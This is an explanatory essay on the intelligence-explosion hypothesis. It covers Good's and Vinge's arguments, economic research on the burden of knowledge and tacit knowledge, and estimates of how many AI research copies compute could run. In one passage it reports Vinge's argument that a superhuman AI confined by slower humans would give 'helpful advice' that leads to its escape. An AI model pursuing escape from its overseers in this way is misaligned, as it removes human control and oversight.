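# The intelligence explosion: machines that invent faster than people, and the threshold at which this begins

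## The idea of an intelligence explosion and its place in the Singularity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems doing AI research make years of progress in months or less. People design machines by thinking, so a machine that thinks well enough could also design machines, including a better version of itself. Mathematicians and computer scientists have speculated about this since the 1950s, but it has lately become a practical concern. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for the possibility now. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

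The intelligence explosion is often called the "Singularity", a broader term for a point after which people can no longer predict or control technological change. The two terms have separate origins, and much of the confusion about the subject comes from treating them as the same thing.

### Good's argument

The best-known form of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last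 invention people need ever make.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned Good's passage into a formal argument in *The Singularity*, spelling out a step that Good left implicit. The first ultraintelligent machine, if people built it, is a machine that people can design. It can design a better machine than people can, so it can design one better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Good's passage doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long each takes to build, and most of the later dispute is about those two quantities.

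Good attached a condition that Chalmers leaves out of his quotation: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Grammatically, the condition applies only to Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make. The intelligence explosion he predicts does not depend on the machine being docile.

The 1965 passage had forerunners. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of such ideas Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". Good (1959) supplied a mechanism in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the machines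 would determine whether the result was a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so it was important to give them the aim of serving people. This version sets a lower threshold than the 1965 passage, because a machine that is good at designing machines is enough to start the process, even if it is poor at everything else.

Good (1962) added that engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and then only a small percentage more to reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

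Good returned to cost in the 1965 paper. He granted that a machine of ordinary abilities would be uneconomical to build, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world, and reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more. Both versions of the argument assume that an exceptional mind takes little more engineering than an ordinary one. That was a guess, and Good presented it as one. He also did not presume to guess the principles on which ultraintelligent machines would build all later machines.

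### Vinge and the Singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to the word "Singularity". According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first used the word in print in January 1983, in an opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. Others had used it before him. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technological change in which John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

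In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted that remark but took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress. Vinge himself gave the Singularity a "precise cause", the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. He thought that without such minds the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He expected superhuman minds to make progress much faster, including the creation of still more intelligent minds at shorter and shorter intervals.

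Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, because solutions have to be tried out in the world itself. Humans can run the trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such trials much faster than we do would be as different from us as we are from other animals, and that we would have to discard our models of how the world works.

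Vinge allowed for more causes of the Singularity than the machine Good described. He listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that link people to computers so closely that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence with computers would be much easier than building an artificial mind from nothing.

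Vinge also rejected Good's condition. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he did not believe that anyone could keep it confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. He did not expect a ban to work either, because each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

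### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s writers were using "Singularity" for at least three different claims, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted into schools.

One school, whose main advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change accelerates steadily. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress doubles about every decade and the twenty-first century will see something like 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. In this sense, the Singularity is the steep part of a smooth curve. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), described it as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and added that growth rates will look almost vertical but stay mathematically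 finite.

Another school, Vinge's, holds that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. To know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you would have to play chess as well as it does, and the same may be true of intelligence in general.

The remaining school is Good's. It holds that intelligence produces technology, and that once technology can produce greater intelligence, that intelligence can produce better technology in turn. In the strongest version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so the process sustains itself like a nuclear chain reaction.

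Yudkowsky observed that the moderate forms of these claims support one another, while the strong forms conflict. Extending today's curves to 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable after smarter-than-human machines arrive, which Vinge's strong claim denies. It also assumes that these machines don't change the pace of the curves, which Good's strong claim denies.

Good's version also supplies a mechanism that the other two lack, in which the inventors themselves become more intelligent. A limit to prediction explains why outsiders could not follow events, but not why events would speed up. Kurzweil's curve does have a feedback behind it, in which tools help make better tools, but as long as people do the inventing, it depends on brains that do not improve. When Kurzweil asks how progress could continue beyond the speed of human thought, he describes the same loop as Good, with a thousand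 scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, inventing ways to become more intelligent still. Chalmers likewise takes the core sense of "Singularity" to be an explosion through Good's mechanism, and sets aside both the loose sense of unpredictable change and the strict sense in which speed and intelligence become infinite.

The strict sense works at least as arithmetic. Suppose that machines as able as people design computer chips, that each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of thinking, and that they then run on the new chips. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could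 become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse. Physical law would stop the series at some point, but Chalmers replies that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit, so speed could increase a long way first.

### What the terms mean

Present-day AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers, usually using large amounts of data, until the model does its task well. Running a model means using the trained version to do work, such as writing code or answering a question. Computing power, or compute, is the quantity and quality of the hardware available for developing and running models.

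Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The definition above falls between these two and implies nothing about speed, since better chips have long run better chip-design software without producing an explosion.

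Automatability is the state in which AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. Cunningham and colleagues stress that this definition concerns capability and price, and that people may keep their research jobs for some time afterwards because firms adopt the systems slowly or regulation limits their use. The cost condition matters because, as Good saw in 1965, a machine that matches a researcher at a hundred times the salary changes very little.

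Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Progress speeds up, as the term is used here, only when its growth rate rises. Capability that doubles every year grows exponentially, but its growth rate is constant, so it does not meet this definition. It would meet it if the doubling time shrank from a year to six months and then to three.

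Two papers from September 2026 define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, as in the chip example. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that packs advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. Growth to infinity would pass through every finite degree of speed-up, so anything that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. A spurt that squeezed five years of progress into six months and then stalled would meet only the looser definition. From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the looser sense, since that is the one that could describe an event in the world, and "singular growth" means growth that passes every finite level before a fixed date.

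Intelligence explosions could also differ in which technologies AI improves. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning data, algorithms, code and working methods, because a company can use an improved system for research almost at once, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes one case in which software improvements are enough, one in which AI must also improve chip technology, and one in which it must improve chip production as well.

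### The chain of claims

The case for an intelligence explosion comes down to three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Machines come to match human inventors, at a cost that makes them worth using.
2. Because computers can copy such machines and run them faster than people think, their number and speed multiply inventive capacity.
3. Part of that capacity goes into better machines, and the gains feed back strongly enough for progress to accelerate.

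In Vinge's description of a future without a Singularity, the intelligence explosion never starts because nobody manages to automate the complicated design work that keeps hardware improving. Progress levels off, leaving the world with some very powerful computers and no way to improve them further. Vinge also doubted that speed alone would be enough. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a single human insight, so speeding up a mind helps only if it is already the right kind of mind.

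Good called the step from capable machines to acceleration unquestionable, but Cunningham and colleagues dispute it. Even after machines take over all AI research, progress could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the machines improve, or if some other input runs short. Chan and colleagues say the likely obstacles are diminishing returns to research, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that take time however clever the researcher is. They think automation could overcome all of these, though they describe their evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

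## How lifespan and slow teaching limit human invention

How much machines could add to inventive capacity depends on what holds human inventors back. Two of the limits come from biology: people die, and they can pass on what they know only by teaching it, which is slow. Some simple accounting shows where these limits act. Over their lifetimes, the researchers of one generation produce

number of researchers × productive years per researcher × output per productive year.

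Lifespan limits how many years a researcher can be productive, and training uses up the first of those years. Slow teaching also limits the number of researchers, because raising and training a new one takes about three decades and occupies people who could otherwise do research. It reduces each researcher's yearly output too, because researchers who can't learn everything relevant have fewer ideas to combine.

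Suppose researchers stop work at 65. If their training ends at 25, they have 40 productive years. If it ends at 31, they have 34, or 15% fewer. To produce as much as before, society would need about 18% more researchers, or each would have to produce about 18% more a year. This assumes that all working years are equally productive and that the extra training adds nothing to a researcher's ability. It also assumes that training has become longer, and the best evidence on that comes from the economist Benjamin Jones.

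### The burden of knowledge

Jones argued that people train for longer because there is more to learn. His paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008), published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009, builds on Isaac Newton's remark that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones wrote that to stand there, "one must first climb up their backs", and the climb gets harder as the body of knowledge grows. The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before reaching the frontier of a field.

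Inventors can respond by studying for longer, which leaves them fewer productive years, or by specializing, which leaves them dependent on colleagues. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example of this dependence. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world able to do it.

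In Jones's model, each person chooses at the start of life between production work and invention. An inventor then picks an area, such as aircraft or drugs, and decides how much of its underlying knowledge to learn. If *D* is the depth of that knowledge and *b* is the share the inventor learns, the education costs (*bD*)^ε, where ε is positive. Learning a larger share makes an inventor more productive. When an area is crowded, inventors duplicate one another's work and become less productive. The members of a team must together know the whole area to turn an idea into an invention, so an inventor who knows a quarter of it needs three teammates.

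In the model, inventors in difficult fields don't train for longer than inventors in easy ones. People avoid the fields that take the most learning until the lack of crowding there makes up for the extra learning, so lifetime earnings are equal in every field. Because inventors spend a fixed share of their earnings on education, they also spend the same amount in every field. That amount buys a smaller share of the knowledge in a deep field, so inventors there specialise more and form larger teams. As technology advances, *D* grows in every field. Inventors then study for longer than their predecessors, and if *D* grows fast enough, they still end up knowing a narrower range.

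The model also gives a formula for long-run growth in productivity:

*g* = (1 − σ)*n* / [1 − φ + *k*(δ − 1/ε)]

Here *n* is the growth rate of the population, and with it the number of researchers, and σ measures how much they duplicate one another's work. φ is positive if existing technology makes new ideas easier to find and negative if it makes them harder to find. The last term represents the burden of knowledge, where δ is how fast the depth of knowledge grows relative to productivity and *k* is how much an inventor's output depends on breadth. If σ and φ are zero and the number of researchers grows by 2% a year, productivity also grows by 2% a year when the last term is zero, but by only 1.33% when it is 0.5. These values are illustrative, since Jones does not estimate them. The formula includes only the loss from narrower expertise, and Jones notes that the years lost to study would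 add to this loss.

Jones looked for these patterns in the 2.9 million utility patents that the United States issued between 1963 and 1999. For the 2.1 million patents from 1975 onwards, the records also include the inventors' names and the earlier patents that each patent cites. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the period, a rise of 35%. Teams grew in all 36 categories of technology.

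Jones measured specialisation by how often people who patented alone changed field between one patent and the next. The probability of changing field fell by about 6% a decade. He left out teams because a narrow specialist can still move between fields by finding new partners. The measure is indirect, and inventors who work alone may differ from those who work in teams.

The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade. Patents don't give birth dates, so Jones found them for about 56,000 inventors by matching names and postcodes against a public website of birthdays. He warns that these people are not a random sample. He included only those who first appear after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35, to avoid counting people whose first patent came before the records begin. The trend therefore covers only about fourteen years, which makes it less certain than the growth in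 team size.

Comparing fields within the same period supports the model's less obvious prediction. In 31 of the 36 categories, including fields as different as X-rays and furniture, the average age at first invention was 29. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 people for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents that those cite, and so on. Patents with deeper knowledge behind them came from larger teams, and solo inventors in deeper areas were less likely to change field.

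Longer training could have other causes, such as universities demanding more qualifications, and so could specialisation, but the two together are harder to explain another way. If people study for longer and still master a narrower range of knowledge, then either there is more to learn before they can contribute something new or teaching has become much less efficient, and Jones thinks the second is unlikely.

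### The age of great achievements

Most patents are minor, so Jones also studied major discoveries. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) covers 544 Nobel laureates and 286 inventors listed in technology almanacs for important advances. In both groups, the average age at the time of the achievement was about 39. That average rose by 5 or 6 years over the twentieth century, or by about 8 after allowing for differences between fields and countries of birth.

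The change is clearest among young scientists. Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011) summarises a later study that Jones co-authored on Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. Before 1905, about two-thirds of laureates did their prize-winning work before the age of 40, and about 20% before 30. By 2000, prize-winning work before 30 had become rare.

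Part of this rise is demographic. A population with more 50-year-olds will produce more discoveries by 50-year-olds, even if careers stay the same. Jones separated the two effects by combining US census data on the number of people of each age with a statistical estimate of how productive people are at each age. In the model, fitted to 294 American-born achievers, the ageing population accounts for about 40% of the rise and a change in careers accounts for 60%.

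Jones estimates that the average age at which great innovators became active in research rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000. The age at which they were most productive rose from about 30 to nearly 40. They did not make up for the late start by becoming more productive in later life, even though people were living longer.

Someone who starts at 31 instead of 23 and retires at 65 has 34 working years instead of 42, a loss of 19%. Jones puts the loss of lifetime potential higher, at 30%, because his curve gives the years around 60 far less weight than the years around 30. The earlier example counts every year equally, so it probably understates the loss from a six-year delay.

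Several pieces of evidence suggest that longer training caused the delay. Over the century, the age at which future laureates received their highest degree rose by about 4 years. That is only half the delay, but further training after the doctorate may explain some of the rest. The world wars provide a natural experiment because they interrupted training. People who were between their first and highest degrees in 1914 or 1939 finished their highest degree about two years later than others did. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later. The First World War had little apparent effect on the age of discovery, but Jones had only ten people in that group. Overall, it seems that people had to make up lost training before they could contribute.

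Physicists in the early twentieth century, by contrast, received their doctorates and made their major discoveries at younger and younger ages until the late 1920s, after which the ages rose again. Quantum mechanics was replacing classical physics during those years, so young physicists had less old theory to master before they reached the frontier. A scientific revolution can therefore reduce how much newcomers must learn. No other field in the data shows a similar dip, which Jones takes as a sign that such revolutions are rare.

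He also uses the shorter careers to explain why output per researcher has fallen. By his estimate, a typical American research worker in 2000 added about 30% as much to productivity as one in 1900, and the 30% loss of lifetime potential accounts for nearly half of that decline. This way of counting is generous, because after the shorter career takes output from 100 to 70, something else still has to take it from 70 to 30. Part of that remaining fall could come from ideas becoming harder to find. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that scientific institutions may waste the extra money and people they receive, or that new ideas may meet more obstacles on the way to becoming products.

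### Why teaching is slow

Nobody can transfer an education in a day, as they can a factory. Jones observes that people begin life with little knowledge and absorb it at a limited rate. Psychologists he cites found that expertise takes at least ten years of training in fields as different as science, music and chess. Each new student still needs those years, even if the teacher has already explained the same material to hundreds of others.

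Books also leave out some of what researchers know. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but have not put fully into words. In *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how such knowledge spread among laboratories trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser first built in Quebec.

In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins reported that no scientist managed to build the laser from written sources alone, even though the laboratories were reputable and there were published articles to work from. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact and discussion. Talking to a "middle man" didn't help.

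Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins explains why lasers built from a circuit diagram failed to work. The diagram shows a wire running from a capacitor to the laser's upper electrode, but not how long the wire should be. The capacitor was large and heavy, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench. This made the wire too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a laboratory with a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The missing information fits in a sentence, but nobody knew to include it until someone noticed that the wire's length mattered.

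In another of Collins's cases, Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how little energy a vibrating piece of it loses. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports that Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat the measurements, partly because they lacked the tacit knowledge. Trust also mattered, and personal contact between scientists helped to create it. Both cases involve delicate apparatus, so they don't show how much science as a whole depends on tacit skill. A mathematician may need less of it than someone who builds lasers.

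### When eminent scientists die

We can test how much useful knowledge scientists never write down by looking at how colleagues do after a scientist dies. The published work is still available, so if the colleagues do worse, they must have been getting something else from the scientist.

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) examined 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57. Each had worked with 47 co-authors on average. After the deaths, these co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8% compared with that of similar researchers whose eminent collaborators were still alive, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. The loss took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of recovery.

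Azoulay and his colleagues conclude that the fall in output came mainly from losing a source of ideas, though they describe the case for this as circumstantial. Co-authors whose research topics overlapped most with those of the dead scientist lost about 12% of their output. Losing the money and introductions that a powerful colleague provides could also explain the fall, but output fell no further for co-authors of scientists with ties to government funding panels, or for those who had worked at the same institution as the dead scientist.

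A second study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), examined how the death of an eminent scientist affects the field as a whole. Its title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The study compared the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 with similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

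After a scientist's death, the number of papers in the subfield by former collaborators fell by 20.7%, a steeper fall than in the earlier study, which counted collaborators' papers on any subject. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Because these people already wrote most of the subfield's papers, their increase fully made up for the collaborators' decline within five years.

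The new work was often good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of their least-cited papers did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, although many had careers elsewhere. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and on research from outside the subfield.

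Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they preferred not to challenge a dominant figure, which fits with their finding that the most eminent scientists left the largest openings. The eminent scientists do not seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the funding panels and another three edited journals. In some subfields, though, close collaborators with influence over funding or publication appear to have kept outsiders away even after the scientist died.

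Death therefore destroys knowledge but also makes room for new ideas, so longer careers would have a downside too. The study doesn't show that science benefits from mortality overall, because it doesn't measure what the newcomers' old fields lost when they moved. The study also warns against applying its results to fields that are organised very differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

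### How much of the limit remains

Writing, teams and institutions already preserve knowledge beyond any one lifetime. The burden of knowledge exists only because they do this so well. If each generation's discoveries were lost, the next would have less to learn but would never get further. Jones estimates that over the twentieth century, the number of knowledge-producing workers in the United States rose about 19-fold and productivity about 6-fold. The burden meant that progress required more researchers, but growth continued because society kept adding them.

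Writing preserves results with little effort, but someone still has to spend years learning to understand and use them. Laboratories employ people of different ages, so older members can usually pass on their tacit skills before they leave. Collins's cases suggest that such skills spread much more slowly between laboratories than within them, especially where people rarely meet.

Researchers deal with specialisation mainly by working in teams. Since the 1950s, co-authorship has increased in nearly every field of science and engineering, and ten specialists together can know more than any one person could learn. But Jones's model assumes that forming and running a team takes no time or effort, whereas real teams spend time finding members and explaining things to one another. A team may also miss a connection between two facts when no member knows both.

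Giving researchers more productive years would bring a worthwhile but limited gain. If they could finish all their training by 20 and still retire at 65, they would have 45 productive years instead of 34, about a third more. Working just as productively until 76 would have the same effect. Either change would raise the output of a fixed number of researchers once, after which progress would still depend on population growth and the difficulty of new problems.

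The tighter limit is how quickly the number of experts can grow. When a field suddenly becomes promising, people can move into it from other fields, but they have to retrain, and their old fields lose them. Training the thousandth expert takes as many years as training the first, whereas a trained AI model can be copied. In Jones's model, where research depends on people, productivity grows at a steady rate only while the number of researchers keeps growing.

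## How copying and speed would multiply inventive capacity

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so a company can copy it onto as many computers as it can afford. Each copy can do whatever the original can, without the decades a human expert spends growing up and studying. Copies can also run day and night, work faster than people and pool what they learn. It is harder to predict how much extra invention this would bring, because a thousand times as much research effort may not produce a thousand times as many discoveries.

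### One education for every copy

Training a leading model can take three months or more, but the developer does it once. After that, each new copy needs only a computer to run on.

Copying also transfers tacit knowledge, such as the wire length that was missing from the laser diagram in Collins's study. In a model, the same numbers hold both facts and know-how, so copying them copies both. But copying can't supply what the model never learned. A model that had learned only from the diagram would probably make the same mistake as people who had only the diagram.

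A single model can also learn from the literature of many fields. This could ease the burden of knowledge, because one model could hold facts that would otherwise be spread among several specialists, although it may still fail to connect them.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls a digital model "immortal" because the same model can run on different hardware. He contrasts it with a hypothetical low-power computer that, like a brain, would learn by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware. Its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed, unless a younger machine had learned to imitate it, a process Hinton compares to education and calls "slow and painful". He had also written of digital computers in 2022 that "the knowledge does not die when the hardware dies" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024).

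Hinton also argues that identical copies can share what they learn directly, whereas people have to explain it to each other. If a thousand copies each study different data, each can work out how its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, should change. The copies then average their changes, and every copy applies the average. Each now has some of what all the others learned, and because they are identical again, they can repeat the process. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time.

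This kind of sharing depends on the copies being the same model, so that a given connection does the same job in each. Sharing also removes any differences that have developed between the copies, which could be a drawback in research. Azoulay and colleagues found that after eminent life scientists died, newcomers brought fresh ideas into the scientists' subfields. A workforce of copies of one model would never lose its experts, and it would gain no newcomers until someone trained a different model.

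### More minds, faster minds and better minds

The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three ways a system could greatly exceed human intelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, and need not be faster than they are.

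Copying and speed help with different problems. If a chemist wants to test a thousand possible materials by calculation, a thousand copies can take one each and finish together. If a problem has ten steps, and each step needs the answer to the one before, extra copies help very little. If each step takes a person a month, the whole problem takes ten months, but a mind that thinks ten times faster could finish it in one. That mind would gain little on any step that consists of waiting for a physical experiment, because the experiment would take just as long.

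People disagree about whether better minds are really different from large numbers of fast ones. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* argues that self-improving AI would resemble the scientific community running at higher speed. It imagines a robot whose brain consists of 100,000 top human minds, each running 100 times faster than a biological one. The essay grants that this would be a "hyperhuman intellect", but says it would understand nothing, in principle, that those humans couldn't have understood given enough centuries. It reasons that people can simulate any computer by carrying out its steps, so enough people with enough time could reproduce whatever an AI does.

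The argument has two weaknesses. People could work through a program by hand and get its answer without understanding why it was right. And a machine thinking at 100 times human speed would do five centuries of human thinking in five years, so being able to understand its work eventually would do little to help people keep up.

Chan and colleagues allow that the quality of researchers may matter separately from their number, since even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a related distinction in a mathematical model of AI research. Improvements in efficiency get more research out of each unit of computing power on the tasks that AI can already do, while improvements in capability let AI do a larger share of the tasks. In the model, progress accelerates by itself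 only if both improve fast enough. Neither can substitute for the other, so running more copies of an AI doesn't complete the tasks that it can't do.

### How many researchers the computers could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, the computing power of a single leading developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation, in the paper's supplementary materials, counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one after another.

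1. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
2. In a set of test tasks in AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues take this as one researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers.
4. The tokens needed for a day's work could be ten times more or ten times fewer, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

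The estimate already includes speed and round-the-clock work, because it divides everything the computers produce in 24 hours by what one person's working day requires. Twenty million researcher-equivalents might be 20 million copies that each do one day's work per day, or 2 million that each do ten. Multiplying the 20 million by ten to account for faster thinking would count speed twice.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI made a similar calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5 model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day, then measured a human working day in tokens in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours and implies 80 million workers. The second used the 100,000 to one million tokens that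 GPT-5 typically needed for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

A different method, which assumes that running a human-level mind takes as much computation as some estimates attribute to the brain, gives a much lower number, about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. Epoch AI considers both methods highly uncertain. Even 100,000 workers would be about ten times the total staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 10,000.

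The larger doubt is what counts as a researcher-equivalent. Today's systems can't do everything a researcher does, so Epoch AI applies its number only to tasks AI can already do. Chan and colleagues describe a future workforce and assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as present ones. If an expert system needed a hundred times as many tokens for a day's work, their estimate of 20 million would fall to 200,000. Both calculations also use all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, most of which would otherwise serve customers.

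Software improvements could also enlarge the workforce without new computers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that drop came from cheaper hardware, but they still expect that after full automation, gains at the present rate would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

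In practice, companies run AI on a far smaller scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and researchers often run several at once. *How agents are transforming work*, also from OpenAI, reports that the heaviest 1% of OpenAI's own users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. These numbers measure running time, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, so they do not mean that each human researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues.

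### When the world had more people

History provides a rough test of whether more minds lead to faster invention. The economist Michael Kremer started from the fact that the cost of making an invention doesn't depend on how many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, doubling the population doubles the number of inventions, and everybody can use all of them. In the simplest version of the model in his 1993 paper, *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the number of people.

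For most of history, better technology also allowed more people to survive. The percentage growth rate of the population should then have risen in proportion to its size, which makes growth faster than exponential. Estimates of world population broadly fit this. Growth was below 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, about 0.04% from then until the year 1, about 0.07% until 1600, and around 2% in the 1960s. In Kremer's main analysis, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher.

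Technology might instead have accelerated independently of population size and caused population to grow faster. Kremer calculated that, for this to match the population record, a doubling of technology would have to multiply its growth rate by eight. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase eightfold.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several regions and almost ended contact between them. The larger regions could support more people, so they should have developed faster. He compared how developed the regions were in about 1500, just after Columbus's voyage had restored contact.

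| Region | Land area (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

By Kremer's account, the level of technology followed the same order as population. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities, agriculture and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and stone tools with handles, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four regions that were still inhabited falling in this order would be 1 in 24.

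That is suggestive, but four regions make a very small sample, and they differed in more than population. A large landmass also has more kinds of plants, animals and climate, which might have helped its inventors regardless of their number. The model matches the ranking of the regions better than it matches the numbers. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate. It also required people to be several times more inventive than his analysis of world population implied. He suggests that errors in the ancient population figures and differences in land quality explain part of the mismatch, but accepts that flaws in the simple model may also contribute.

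The figures are uncertain, since those before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Kremer got similar results from other published estimates, but *20 Century* notes that agreement among such long-run estimates does not make them correct.

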